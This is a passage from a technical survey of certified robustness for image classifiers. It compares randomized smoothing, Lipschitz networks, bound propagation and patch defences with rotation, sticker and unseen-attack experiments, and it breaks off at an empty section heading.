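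The clean accuracy differs because the two radii need different amounts of noise. With the 10,000 votes per image that Hedayatnia and colleagues used, even a unanimous vote gives a radius of only about 3.2σ. For σ = 0.5 the maximum is 1.6, so a radius of 3 requires σ = 1, and the extra noise lowers clean accuracy by 11 points. Without noise, a large classifier of the same family reaches 88.6% on ImageNet, according to *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025).

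Much of smoothing's lead over LipNeXt at radius 1, 64% against 22.4%, comes from pretrained models, which Lipschitz networks cannot use. Smoothing also gives a weaker guarantee and needs far more computation. Each certificate has a 0.1% chance of error, which Hu and colleagues consider unacceptable where security is critical, and takes 10,000 runs through a denoiser with 552 million parameters. Partly because of this computation, Hedayatnia and colleagues ran certification on only 100 ImageNet images, so the 95% confidence interval around the 64% figure runs from roughly 54% to 73%. The previous best method certified 59%, so some or all of the improvement could be due to chance.

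On CIFAR-10 the two approaches are closer. Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 46.6% of images at an L2 radius of 1, with a clean accuracy of 75.2%. At a radius of 0.5, SmoothAdv, an older smoothing method, does slightly better than theirs, certifying 63.4% of images with a clean accuracy of 80.1%. LipNeXt certifies fewer images at a slightly smaller radius, but it misclassifies far fewer unaltered images.

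Some newer smoothing results are not comparable with these. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on both datasets, and speedups of up to 494 times on small devices. The method replaces most of the network with a linear approximation around the image and samples from the output distribution it predicts. Such approximations are accurate for small changes, but smoothing noise is large. With σ = 0.5, a typical noise vector for an image 224 pixels square has an L2 length of about 194. The confidence bound accounts for sampling error but not for error in the approximation, so it applies to the real network only as far as the approximation is accurate.

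A radius can also be invalid. Some systems discard noisy copies on which the classifier is unsure and count votes among the rest. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar, 2026) shows that putting this filtered vote into the usual formula can overstate the radius. Suppose a filter discards 90% of the copies and "cat" wins 90% of those that remain, with σ = 0.5 and two classes. The usual formula gives a radius of 0.64. But as shares of all copies, the remaining "cat" votes are only 9% and the remaining "dog" votes are 1%. The formula is valid for these shares and gives a radius of 0.25. In a published system with such a filter, Khilji and colleagues found label changes inside the radii computed from the filtered vote.

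### Certified accuracy in the L-infinity norm

Bound propagation usually certifies robustness to L-infinity changes, and its main public test is the annual VNN-COMP. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports this year's results. α,β-CROWN again placed first of 13 programs. It settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, proving 1,982 and finding counterexamples for 1,182. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which two researchers built in two months with an AI coding tool, settled 3,108.

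The winner's success rate of 94% is not a certified accuracy. Many of the problems concern small controllers, such as the aircraft networks with five inputs, and the designers of several image benchmarks removed the pictures that were too easy to verify. The description of one new benchmark does include certified accuracies. Kaulen trained six image classifiers for it and ran α,β-CROWN on 10,000 test images for each. On CIFAR-10, the best classifier has a certified accuracy of 66.0% at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 and a clean accuracy of 83.5%. At 8/255, the best figures are 35.5% certified and 57.2% clean. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes and smaller pictures than ImageNet, they are 28.4% and 41.9% at 1/255.

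Some of the uncertified images may be safe, because the verifier had a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. For a wider CIFAR-10 network at a radius of 2/255, it proved 60.3% of images robust and ran out of time on 14.3%, so the true share is between 60.3% and 74.6%. The range for the narrower network is 66.0% to 72.6%, which overlaps with the wider network's range, so it isn't yet known which is more robust.

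The gap between certified robustness and robustness to known attacks is much wider at 8/255. In the best uncertified result on CIFAR-10 that Brau and colleagues report, known attacks failed on 74% of images. Such tests usually allow changes of up to 8/255. At that radius, the best certified figure in Kaulen's table is 35.5%. The two figures describe different networks, and a new attack could lower the 74%.

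The verified networks are also small by current standards. The vision transformers in the competition have two or three layers and fewer than 80,000 parameters, and the radius for them is 1/255. One network with 138 million parameters takes full-size ImageNet pictures, but it is used in only 18 problems, some of which allow only one pixel to change. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect or as lacking a counterexample, although α,β-CROWN gave only one such answer.

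Cullen and colleagues point out that the competition leaves out smoothing and Lipschitz methods. No shared test ranks these two kinds of method alongside the kind the competition covers, and comparing published figures across all three requires converting between norms.

### What the radii allow an attacker to change

An L2 radius of 1 covers changing one colour value of one pixel from zero to full. Turning a black pixel white changes three colour values and has an L2 size of √3, or about 1.73, so it falls outside that radius. A radius of 3 covers turning three black pixels white in an image 224 pixels square, which has 50,176 pixels.

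A perturbation of size 1, spread evenly over that image's 150,528 values, changes each value by 255/√150,528, or 0.66 of a level. Image files store only whole levels, so an attacker can change at most 255², or 65,025, values by one level each, which is 43% of the total. At 36/255, the other ImageNet radius in the LipNeXt tests, the limit is 1,296 values, or less than 1%.

The same L2 radius allows a more visible change in a small image because the change is spread over fewer values. In a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 values, a radius of 1 allows every value to change by 4.6 levels, and a radius of 108/255 allows 1.9.

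Even the largest of these radii fails to cover some changes that hardly anyone would notice. Brightening every pixel of a 224×224 photograph by two levels out of 255 changes it by an L2 distance of 3.04, just beyond the radius of 3 at which Hedayatnia and colleagues certify 29% of images. Cullen and colleagues point out that certified radii are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks.

### Converting between norms

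An attacker need not measure changes in the defender's norm. Cullen and colleagues give a rule for what a certificate in one norm guarantees in another. If a model has a certified radius r in the Lp norm and the input has d values, the guaranteed radius in the Lq norm is

min(d^(1/q − 1/p), 1) × r.

When p = 2 and q is infinite, 1/q is 0, so the factor is d^(−1/2), which divides the L2 radius by √d, as with smoothing. For d = 150,528, an L2 radius of 1 becomes an L-infinity radius of 0.0026, or 0.66/255.

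The factor for converting an L-infinity radius to an L2 radius is 1. An L-infinity radius of 8/255 guarantees an L2 radius of only 8/255, because an L2 attacker can put the whole change into one value, and the certificate covers a change of at most eight levels in each value. Converting an L2 radius to L-infinity and back therefore shrinks it, and on the large image an L2 radius of 1 becomes 0.0026.

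Beyond the converted radius, the certificate no longer excludes an attack, but the model may still resist one. With that reservation, the rule puts the results of the three methods on one scale:

| Dataset and method | Certified radius | Guaranteed change to every value, in levels of 255 | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 36/255 | 0.09 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
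| ImageNet, LipNeXt | L2, 1 | 0.66 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | L2, 1 | 0.66 | 79% | 64% |
| ImageNet, smoothing | L2, 3 | 1.97 | 68% | 29% |
| CIFAR-10, LipNeXt | L2, 108/255 | 1.95 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-10, SmoothAdv | L2, 0.5 | 2.3 | 80.1% | 63.4% |
| CIFAR-10, smoothing with denoiser | L2, 1 | 4.6 | 75.2% | 46.6% |
| CIFAR-10, bound propagation | L-infinity, 2/255 | 2 | 83.5% | 66.0% |
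| CIFAR-10, bound propagation | L-infinity, 8/255 | 8 | 57.2% | 35.5% |

The ImageNet rows assume images 224 pixels square. At about two levels per value on CIFAR-10, the three methods certify between 56% and 66% of images. They differ more in clean accuracy, with LipNeXt at least nine points ahead. The conversion favours bound propagation because its certificates are already in L-infinity.

The loss from conversion is much smaller when the attacker controls only a few values. In *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, Li (2026) studied language models that detect attacks from written summaries of network traffic. Some features in these summaries depend on the remote server, while others, such as port numbers and packet counts, can be set directly by an intruder. Li added smoothing noise only to the features an intruder can set, of which there are 14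 to 27 depending on the dataset. The assumed attacker can shift each of these by up to 5% of its range, an L-infinity budget of 0.05.

To cover an attacker who can change each of d features by up to 0.05, the L2 radius must be at least 0.05 × √d, which is 0.19 for 14 features and 0.25 for 25. On two datasets, 55% to 100% of samples kept a certificate at this threshold, depending on the configuration, and the median certified radii were well above it, at 0.45 to 0.96. The threshold is low here because √d is only 3.7 for 14 features, compared with 388 for a large photograph.

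These results depend on the budget and on training. The same threat model also considers shifts of up to 30% of each feature's range, which raise the thresholds to 1.12 and 1.5, above every median radius that Li reports. On a third dataset, certified accuracy was 24% or lower with the standard method, but rose to 76% and 69% for the two language models when they were trained on more noisy examples. Those higher figures apparently apply at radii of 0.15 or less, below the 0.26 that the 5% budget requires on that dataset. The certificates also assume that the intruder leaves all other features unchanged, including some timing patterns that can be altered with sustained effort.

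### What a benchmark radius shows

At an L2 radius of 1 on CIFAR-10, the original 2019 smoothing method certified 22% of images, and the best method now certifies 46.6%. Comparisons at a fixed radius are fair only if the clean accuracy and the number of test images are also similar. For example, at a radius of 108/255 on CIFAR-10, an older Lipschitz network called AOL certifies 49.0% of images, more than LipNeXt does when trained without synthetic data. But AOL's clean accuracy is only 71.6%, and it does worse than LipNeXt at the smaller radii.

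Hu and colleagues chose their radii by convention, using 36/255 because it is common in papers on Lipschitz networks and 1 because it is common in papers on smoothing. Neither number comes from a study of what an attacker would do to a photograph. Li instead started with the features an intruder can set and a budget for each, then checked how many certificates were large enough. The 5% budget was still an assumption.

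Whether a radius is large also depends on the data. Cullen and colleagues give the example of a certified radius of 2, which might include every other sample in one dataset and none in another. They add that results on the standard image collections often fail to carry over to other data because these collections are not very diverse. A hospital or a car maker would have to measure certified accuracy again on its own images, at a radius based on the changes its attackers can make.

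## Experiments with image transformations and patches

Without special equipment, an attacker can brighten or rotate a photograph, or put a sticker on the object in it. The L2 size of such a change is easy to calculate and compare with a certified radius. The largest radius in the ImageNet results above was 3. On a 224 × 224 pixel image with values from 0 to 1, all of these changes can have an L2 size many times larger than that.

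### Common attacks in L2 units

Raising all 150,528 colour values of the image by 10% of the brightness range has an L2 size of 0.1 × √150,528, or 39.

A patch 50 pixels square covers 5% of the image and contains 7,500 colour values. If each value changes by 0.5, the L2 size of the change is 0.5 × √7,500, or about 43. If the changes vary but average 0.5, the L2 size is larger. A patch that changes each value by 0.5 can cover at most 12 pixels if it is to stay within an L2 radius of 3.

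The L2 size of a rotation or shift depends on the picture. Moving a picket fence sideways changes the pixel values much more than moving a clear sky. Part of the change is easy to calculate, because programs that shift an image often fill the empty strip with black. A one-pixel shift blackens one column, which has 672 colour values. If these were mid-grey before, that column alone contributes an L2 size of 0.5 × √672, or about 13. Rotation leaves black triangles at the corners, and the same assumption gives a minimum size for any angle.

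| Change to a 224×224 image | Share of values counted | L2 size |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness raised by 10% of the range | 100% | 39 |
| 50×50 patch, every value changed by 0.5 | 5% | 43 |
| Shift by 1 pixel, black strip only | 0.4% | at least 13 |
| Shift by 22 pixels, black strip only | 10% | at least 61 |
| Rotation by 1°, black corners only | 0.9% | at least 18 |
| Rotation by 30°, black corners only | 15% | at least 76 |

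Adding more smoothing noise would not make the certified radii as large as these perturbations. With 100,000 noisy copies of each image, randomized smoothing can certify a radius of at most about 3.8 times the noise level σ, so a radius of 39 needs a σ of about 10. That is ten times the whole range from black to white, and no classifier could recognise an image under that much noise.

Whether such changes actually fool a classifier is a matter for experiment.

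### Rotations and shifts

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, let an attacker rotate each test image by up to 30° and shift it by up to about 10% of its width and height. They tried 775 combinations of rotation and shift per image and counted the image as correct only if the classifier labeled every version correctly. Accuracy fell from 76% to 31% on ImageNet, from 93% to 3% on CIFAR-10 and from 99% to 26% on handwritten digits.

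Most of the drop in accuracy on ImageNet came from choosing the transformation. One random transformation lowered accuracy only to 63%, but the worst of ten lowered it to 48%. An attacker can therefore do well without any knowledge of the model by submitting ten versions of a picture and reading the answers. Following the gradient, the standard method for Lp attacks, lowered accuracy only to 63%. The classifier's error rises and falls many times as the angle changes, so the search tends to stop at a local maximum.

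Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the classifier failed because the transformation pushed part of the object out of the frame. They placed the pictures on a larger black canvas, so that nothing was lost, and trained new classifiers on these padded images. Accuracy on ImageNet still fell from 74% to 15%.

A 30° rotation is easy to see, although people still recognise the object. Much smaller changes can also cause errors, even in later and larger models. *Lost in Translation* (2024) tested several approaches to making classifiers stable under shifts. The most accurate model it tested was DINOv2, a large pretrained image model, but its robustness to one-pixel shifts chosen to fool it was below 63%.

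Training helps somewhat. Engstrom and colleagues gained less than three points on ImageNet by adding random rotations and shifts to the training images. Training on the worst of ten random transformations raised accuracy under attack to 53%, and adding a vote over randomly transformed copies of the input raised it to 56%. These figures are upper bounds because the search tried angles 2° apart and shifts 12 pixels apart. It would miss an error that occurs only between those points, and the angles that fool a classifier often form several separate ranges.

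### Stickers on road signs

Patches became the best-known physical attack because anyone can print one. In 2018 Eykholt and colleagues made classifiers misread stop signs by putting stickers on them (Saxena, Verma and colleagues, 2026, *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*). Later work found patterns that make a detector, the program that locates signs in a camera picture, miss a sign or report one that isn't there. Nearly all of these experiments used research models.

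Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested the attacks on commercially sold cars. They borrowed or rented four recent models from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Under an agreement with the manufacturers, they did not reveal which four they tested, but they listed five models that include them: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson.

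Wang and colleagues tried to use stickers to hide stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs from the cars. An attacker normally has no access to a car's software, so the team designed the stickers against two public detectors and tested whether the effect carried over to the cars. They used the three published methods whose attacks had already carried over between research models outdoors, including RP2, the method behind the 2018 stickers. None had public code, so the team rebuilt them and checked that they worked about as well as reported, or better, on the models they were designed for.

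The tests took place on an empty rooftop car park on sunny afternoons. Each car started about 50 metres from the sign and approached at 5 mph. An attack succeeded if the dashboard failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. One car recognised only stop signs, two only speed limits and one both, so there were five functions to attack. Combining these with three methods and two public detectors gave 30 cases, and the team ran each one three times.

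In 28 of the 30 combinations, every attempt failed. The other two, both against the stop-sign function of the same car, worked all three times. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with the average of 51.6% the original papers reported for transfer between models. All four cars recognised the unaltered signs every time.

Wang and colleagues traced part of the difference to memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one second, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars still treated the sign as present. To hide a sign from such a car, an attack has to work throughout the approach, because a single moment of correct detection is enough to store the sign. Suppose the approach consists of m stretches, each just long enough for the car to store a sign, and the attack fools the detector with probability fᵢ in stretch i. Then

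- a hiding attack succeeds with probability f₁ × f₂ × … × fₘ;
- an attack that makes a false sign appear succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − f₁) × (1 − f₂) × … × (1 − fₘ).

If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of five stretches, it hides a sign in all five 3% of the time and makes a false sign appear in at least one 97% of the time. Earlier papers averaged over the stretches, which gives 50% in both cases. When Wang and colleagues applied their formula to RP2 with full knowledge of the detector, the attack's success rate in hiding a stop sign fell from 57% to 7%.

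Memory can't be the whole explanation, because the car without it resisted all six attacks on its stop-sign function, and the car that two attacks fooled had memory. The six attacks more likely failed because stickers designed for one model often do not work on another.

The low success rate is also limited evidence of safety. At 5 mph a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, which gives it many chances to store a sign. At 30 mph it takes less than four seconds, so a hiding attack might work better in traffic. Wang and colleagues did not try false signs on the cars, although their formula suggests that memory makes this attack easier. They estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023. That estimate counts all sales of five brands, but they tested one model from each of four.

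### Certifying an angle instead of pixels

A rotation can change all 150,528 values of an image, but the angle alone determines how they change. A certifier can therefore prove that the classifier's answer stays the same for every angle in a range, without covering the other images at the same L2 distance.

The four-pixel classifier, which answers "cat" when its score is negative, shows how much this can gain. If every pixel changes by b levels from its original brightness of 100, the score is

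3(100 + b) − 4(100 + b) + 80 = −20 − b.

The answer is therefore "cat" for every b above −20. This proof covers every possible brightening, up to b = 155, where all four pixels are white and the L2 distance is 310. The certified L2 radius was 4. However, the new certificate does not cover a change of one level to a single pixel, which the L2 certificate does.

For a neural network, one can adapt either bound propagation or smoothing. DeepG, a system from 2019, adapts bound propagation. For each pixel, it computes two linear functions of the rotation angle, an upper and a lower bound on the pixel's value. An ordinary bound-propagation verifier then starts from these bounds. Splitting the range of angles into shorter pieces tightens the bounds but requires more runs.

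TSS, from 2021, adds random noise to the parameter of the transformation. Brightness is a simple case because raising it by 0.1 and then by 0.2 is the same as raising it by 0.3, apart from the cut-off at white. The smoothing proof then works as before, with one brightness value in place of all the pixels. If the classifier outputs "cat" for 99% of copies whose brightness is randomly altered with a standard deviation of 0.1, the certified change in brightness is 0.1 × 2.33, or 0.23. Applied to every value of the large image, this change has an L2 size of 90.

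Rotations do not combine exactly, because a computer has to estimate new pixel values each time it turns an image. Two rotations of 10° therefore give a slightly different picture from one of 20°. TSS samples many angles and calculates how much the picture can change between one sampled angle and the next. If the certified L2 radius at each sampled angle is larger than that change, no angle in between can alter the answer, which a grid search cannot guarantee. This is a concrete example of the claim by Mangal and colleagues that Lp robustness is the bedrock for other kinds, since the proof for a large rotation uses much smaller L2 balls.

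### A patch proof, step by step

A patch can't be described by a few parameters, because the attacker chooses every pixel in it, but it leaves the rest of the image unchanged. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses this fact in a proof that works for any image classifier. The defender doesn't know where the patch is, so the system covers different parts of the image with blank squares, called masks, and compares the classifier's predictions.

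At least one mask in the set must hide the whole patch, wherever the patch lies. In a row of six pixels with a patch two pixels wide, three masks of three pixels are enough if they start at pixels 1, 3 and 4. In general, if the patch is p pixels wide and neighbouring masks start s pixels apart, each mask must be at least p + s − 1 pixels wide. For a patch 32 pixels square on a 224-pixel image, PatchCleanser uses a 6-by-6 grid of masks, each 64 pixels square, with neighbouring masks starting 33 pixels apart.

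The system then classifies an image as follows.

1. It applies each mask on its own. If all 36 answers agree, it returns that answer.
2. If they disagree, it takes each mask whose answer differs from the most common one and adds every mask in turn as a second mask. If all the resulting answers match the first mask's answer, it returns that answer.
3. If no mask passes this test, it returns the most common answer from step 1.

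The certificate for a test image requires the classifier to label the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. There are 666 pairs, including each mask paired with itself. If the classifier is right on all of them, no patch of the assumed size can make the system return a wrong label.

To see why, suppose the clean image shows a dog and the attacker adds a patch. Call a mask that hides the whole patch H. With H in place, the attacked image is identical to the clean image with H in place, because the patch was the only difference. The classifier therefore says "dog" under H, and also under H together with any other mask. Each of the three ways in which the system can return an answer now gives "dog":

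- If it returns the answer in step 1, all the masks agree. H is one of them and gives "dog".
- If it returns the answer of some mask N in step 2, every second mask agreed with N. H was one of those second masks, and N and H together give "dog".
- If it reaches step 3 and the most common answer is wrong, then H, which gives "dog", was among the masks tested in step 2. It would have passed, because "dog" survives every second mask. The system would then have stopped at step 2, which is a contradiction. The most common answer must therefore be "dog".

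The proof holds whatever the patch contains and however the attacker designed it. But it requires the true label, so Xiang and colleagues compute certificates for labelled test images and do not guarantee anything about an individual image in deployment.

### Certified accuracy against patches

On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certifies 62.1% of test images against one square patch that covers 2% of the picture. Its clean accuracy is 83.9%, within one percentage point of the same classifier's accuracy without the defence. The best earlier method certified 26.0% and had a clean accuracy of 54.6%.

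| Training and images | Patch assumed | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 1% of the image | 66.4% |
| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 2% | 62.1% |
| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 8% (64×64) | 46.1% |
| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | One square, 25% (112×112) | 20.5% |
| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | Any one rectangle up to 1% | 49.8% |
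| Standard PatchCleanser, ImageNet | Two squares of 1% each | 45.8% |
| Ordinary training, traffic signs | One square, 2.4% | 4.8% |
| Training on masked pictures, traffic signs | One square, 2.4% | 60.0% |

A patch covering 2% of the image can change 3,072 values by the full range, an L2 size of up to 55. The certificate therefore covers some changes far larger than the L2 radius of 3, at which the best smoothing result was 29%. It does not cover brightening the whole image by one level out of 255, which has an L2 size of only 1.5, because that changes pixels outside the patch.

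Saxena and colleagues applied PatchCleanser to photographs of German road signs. With an ordinary classifier it failed almost completely, because a mask large enough to hide the patch can also hide the symbol that distinguishes one sign from another, such as the digits on speed limits of 30, 50 and 80. In one of the networks, covering the centre of the picture raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%, and none of 651 speed limit signs received a certificate. Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifiers on pictures with two masks, often over the centre. With the same masks and proof as before, the better of the two networks now certified 60.0%.

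They also tested actual patches, though only digitally. The original defence classified 74.6% of the attacked pictures correctly, slightly fewer than the same network without the defence. The retrained version classified 85.7% correctly. The patches were designed to fool the undefended network, so an attack aimed at the defence itself could lower the 85.7%, but not below the certified 60.0%, apart from sampling error.

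*CertMask* (Lyu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a higher figure on ImageNet, 75.5% for a 2% patch, with only one round of masking. Its masks hide every possible patch exactly k times, six in the main tests. If the predictions for the masked images disagree, the system returns any label that appears exactly k times, and otherwise the most common label. The paper's four theorems concern the number of masks needed to hide a patch k times, but they do not prove that the vote recovers the right label, and in the worst case it does not. Suppose the six masks that hide the patch give the correct label, "dog", one other mask also gives "dog", and the rest give "cat". No label then appears exactly six times, so the system returns "cat". Until a proof rules out such cases, the 75.5% is not comparable with PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

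### What the extended certificates still assume

Defenders of certification can reply that these methods show certificates needn't stay within Lp balls, because researchers can certify against an attack once they can describe it precisely. This reply is partly persuasive, since PatchCleanser provided provable defenses against a large class of physical attacks with almost no loss of clean accuracy. Researchers can even prepare for attacks that nobody uses yet. In *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional ℓp Threat Models*, Levine and Feizi (2022) certified against changes that alter a few pixels completely and others slightly, while noting that attacks of this kind had not yet appeared in practice.

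Each extension, however, requires its own assumptions about the attacker, including a maximum size for patches. Papers on patch defences usually assume about 2% of the image, and *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) uses 2% to 2.4% because earlier papers did. On a road sign 75 centimetres wide that fills the picture, 2.4% corresponds to a sticker about 12 centimetres square, but an attacker could print a larger one. Xiang and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee weakens if the defender underestimates the patch's size or shape. The defender can assume a larger patch to be safe, but then certifies fewer images, as the table shows.

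Another assumption is that there is only one patch. The proof extends to several, and Xiang and colleagues applied it to two. On the 500 images they used, certified accuracy was 45.8% for two patches of 1% each, compared with 63.2% for a single patch of 2%. Computation also grows quickly with the number of patches. For two patches, the classifier has to be right under every combination of four masks. With 36 mask positions, there are 82,251 such combinations, compared with 666 for one patch and about 4.5 million for three. Certified accuracy also depends on the patch's shape, and fell from 68.2% for a 1% square to 49.8% when the patch could be any rectangle of the same area.

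Separate certificates for two kinds of change also do not certify the two combined. Suppose a system has one proof for rotations of up to 30° and another for patches covering up to 2% of the image. Neither proof covers a rotated picture with a sticker on it, because the first holds only if nothing else has changed and the second only if every pixel outside the patch is original. Attackers have good reason to combine changes. When Engstrom and colleagues added small L-infinity perturbations to rotations and shifts, the losses in accuracy roughly added up. One could certify a rotation and a patch together, but the proof would have to cover every patch at every angle.

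In use, the image that arrives may already carry a patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) adapts PatchCleanser's test to this situation by requiring the label for every masked version to match the label for the unmasked image. It proves that if a patch changes the classifier's label for a certified image, the patched image always fails the test, because the mask that hides the patch restores the original label, which no longer matches. The system may still return the correct label, but it cannot certify it.

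The MRCert method uses up to four masks at once to recognise and certify pictures that already contain one patch. On ImageNet, it succeeds at this harder task for 35.1% of pictures. The patch is 16 pixels wide and covers a quarter of the area that PatchCleanser's main result assumes. The proof also assumes that every incoming picture is either clean or altered only by one patch of the stated size.

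None of these descriptions covers the false signs that Wang and colleagues analysed. The attacker prints a poster and either covers the whole face of a sign with it or puts it up where there was no sign. Once a detector has cropped the poster from the scene, the attacker controls every pixel that the classifier receives, and a mask that hid the whole patch would leave nothing to classify.

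## Experiments just outside the certified region

Stickers and rotations are so large in an Lp norm that no small certified ball could include them. The proof also does not cover changes only slightly larger than the certified radius, but the model may still be robust to them. Certified radii are often smaller than the true robust radius, and training against small changes might also help against other attacks.

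### How near the closest known attacks are

Cullen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Et Tu Certifications*, measured how far beyond the certified radius an attacker has to go. They searched for the smallest L2 perturbation that would change the label a smoothed classifier gives an image. The new label also had to have a large enough vote margin to be certified.

The certification-aware attack uses certificates to choose its step sizes. While the image keeps its original label, any step shorter than the certified radius is too short to change that label. Once the label changes, the attack uses the new label's certificate to determine how far the image can move back towards the original without losing the new label. The table compares this attack with PGD, the standard gradient-based attack, at a noise level σ of 0.5.

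| Dataset | Attack | Success rate | Median L2 size | Distance beyond the certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Certification-aware | 90% | 2.02 | 82% |
| Handwritten digits | PGD | 91% | 2.17 | 96% |
| CIFAR-10 | Certification-aware | 91% | 0.83 | 56% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 92% | 0.92 | 72% |
| ImageNet | Certification-aware | 63% | 1.14 | 127% |
| ImageNet | PGD | 82% | 2.05 | 211% |

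A CIFAR-10 image with a certified radius of 0.5 would typically have a known adversarial example at a distance of about 0.78. The smoothing theorems do not establish whether attacks exist just beyond the certified radius, but on these networks they do. The closest adversarial example may be even closer, since the search can miss it.

The ImageNet comparison is somewhat biased toward the new attack because the medians cover only successful attacks, and PGD succeeded on many more images, some of which were probably harder to attack. The new attack was also faster on ImageNet, taking 4.5 seconds per image compared with 51 for PGD.

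None of these results breaks a certificate, as Cullen, Liu and colleagues stress. They conclude that operators should keep certificates secret, along with the vote shares, because anyone who knows σ can compute the certificates from them. This would hinder an attacker who can only send images and read the answers, but not one who has the model and can run the certifier. Defenders usually have to assume that the attacker has this access.

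### Unseen attacks on adversarially trained models

Most evidence on whether robustness carries over to other kinds of attack comes from models without certificates. In adversarial training, developers attack the training images as the model learns and teach it to label them correctly. The resulting model often withstands known attacks, but its robustness is very hard to prove.

In *CTBENCH* (2024), a comparison of training methods, known attacks at an L-infinity radius of 2/255 failed on 72.4% of CIFAR-10 images for a model with standard adversarial training. However, the verifier could not certify any of the first ten images it tried, with 1,000 seconds for each. For the best model trained with certification in mind, attacks failed on 67.7% of images and the verifier certified 64.4%. Findings about models with standard adversarial training may therefore not hold for models trained for certification.

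Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 models against various attacks on a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They tested the models trained against L-infinity or L2 changes on six attacks not used in those models' training. Four of the attacks were new, and optimise artificial fog, snow, a striped noise pattern or the coefficients of a compressed JPEG file. The other two were an L1 attack and one that warps the picture. A score of 100 means that a model does as well as one trained against that attack.

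L-infinity training helped against the unseen attacks, but training against larger changes helped less. An ordinary model had an average score of 14.0 against these attacks. Training against changes of up to 4 brightness levels raised the average to 42.3, while training against 32 levels raised it only to 31.8. The score against L-infinity attacks rose from 72.1 at 4 levels to 88.1 at 32, so choosing between these two models by that score alone would have favored the one with the lower average against unseen attacks. Training against L2 changes gave the best average, 50.7.

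A 2023 revision of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, uses eight attacks on all of ImageNet and reports plain accuracy. A human study checked that the attacks preserved the meaning of the pictures.

| Model | Trained against | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under L-infinity attack, 4/255 | Average accuracy under eight unseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Nothing | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
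| ResNet-50 | L-infinity, 8/255 | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
| ResNet-50 | L2, 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| ViT-base | L-infinity, 4/255 | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large | Nothing | 87.3% | 0.0% | 19.2% |
| DINOv2 | Nothing | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

The three ResNet-50 rows support the claim by Mangal and colleagues that Lp robustness is a foundation for other kinds, though the gain is small. But DINOv2, which had no adversarial training, did best on the unseen attacks. This shows that a model can do relatively well outside the Lp ball without being very robust inside it. It does not show that adversarial training is useless, because DINOv2 is a larger model with far more pretraining.

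Accuracy also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. The adversarially trained ViT kept 52.6% accuracy under the JPEG attack but only 8.1% under one that overlays coloured polygons. DINOv2 kept 14.3% under the JPEG attack and 46.2% under the polygon attack. The JPEG attack makes many small, limited changes to the compressed image, which may be why training on small pixel changes helps against it.

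*OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) is the largest study of this kind, covering 706 models. Most were trained to resist one Lp attack on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. The tests varied either the attack or the images.

Under new attacks on the usual test images, average accuracy fell by 18 percentage points for CIFAR-10 models trained against L-infinity perturbations, 42 points for those trained against L2 perturbations, and 22 points for ImageNet models trained against L-infinity perturbations. Part of the 42-point drop occurred because one new attack could exceed the L2 models' training radius of 0.5. It could change every value by 8/255, an L2 size of up to 1.7.

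When the usual attack was applied to new images, such as photographs from another collection or pictures with artificial fog, the drops were 18, 20 and 27 points. So a model can lose much of its robustness even if attackers only make changes of the expected kind and size.

Li and colleagues also asked whether a model's robustness to the attack it trained on predicts its robustness to others. It predicted robustness well at larger radii and under other Lp norms. Among the CIFAR-10 models trained in L-infinity, it had almost no relation to robustness against an attack that slightly warps the image, or against one that limits the change by an estimate of how different two pictures look to people. Robustness to an attack that shifts colours, however, did rise with Lp robustness.

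Progress on the standard benchmark has therefore brought smaller gains against unseen attacks. Among the L-infinity models that Li and colleagues list for CIFAR-10, the most robust withstands the kind of attack it was trained on for 70.7% of images, and the least robust for 43.3%. Against the six unseen attacks, the figures are 35.8% and 24.8%, so the gap narrows from 27 points to 11. If the linear trend continued, a model with perfect robustness to the attack it was trained on would reach only 52% on the unseen ones. This is a rough estimate, since the trend is weak for several of the attacks.

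Other training methods can do better outside the ball. One model, trained on changes limited by perceptual distance and with an extra penalty for unstable internal features, averaged 55% accuracy under the four unseen attacks that are not defined by an Lp norm. A model with standard adversarial training averaged 19%. Inside the ball, the first model did worse, withstanding 29% of L-infinity attacks compared with 49% for the second. Two of the four unseen attacks also limit their changes by the same type of perceptual distance, so they were not entirely new to the first model.

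### Certified models on corrupted images

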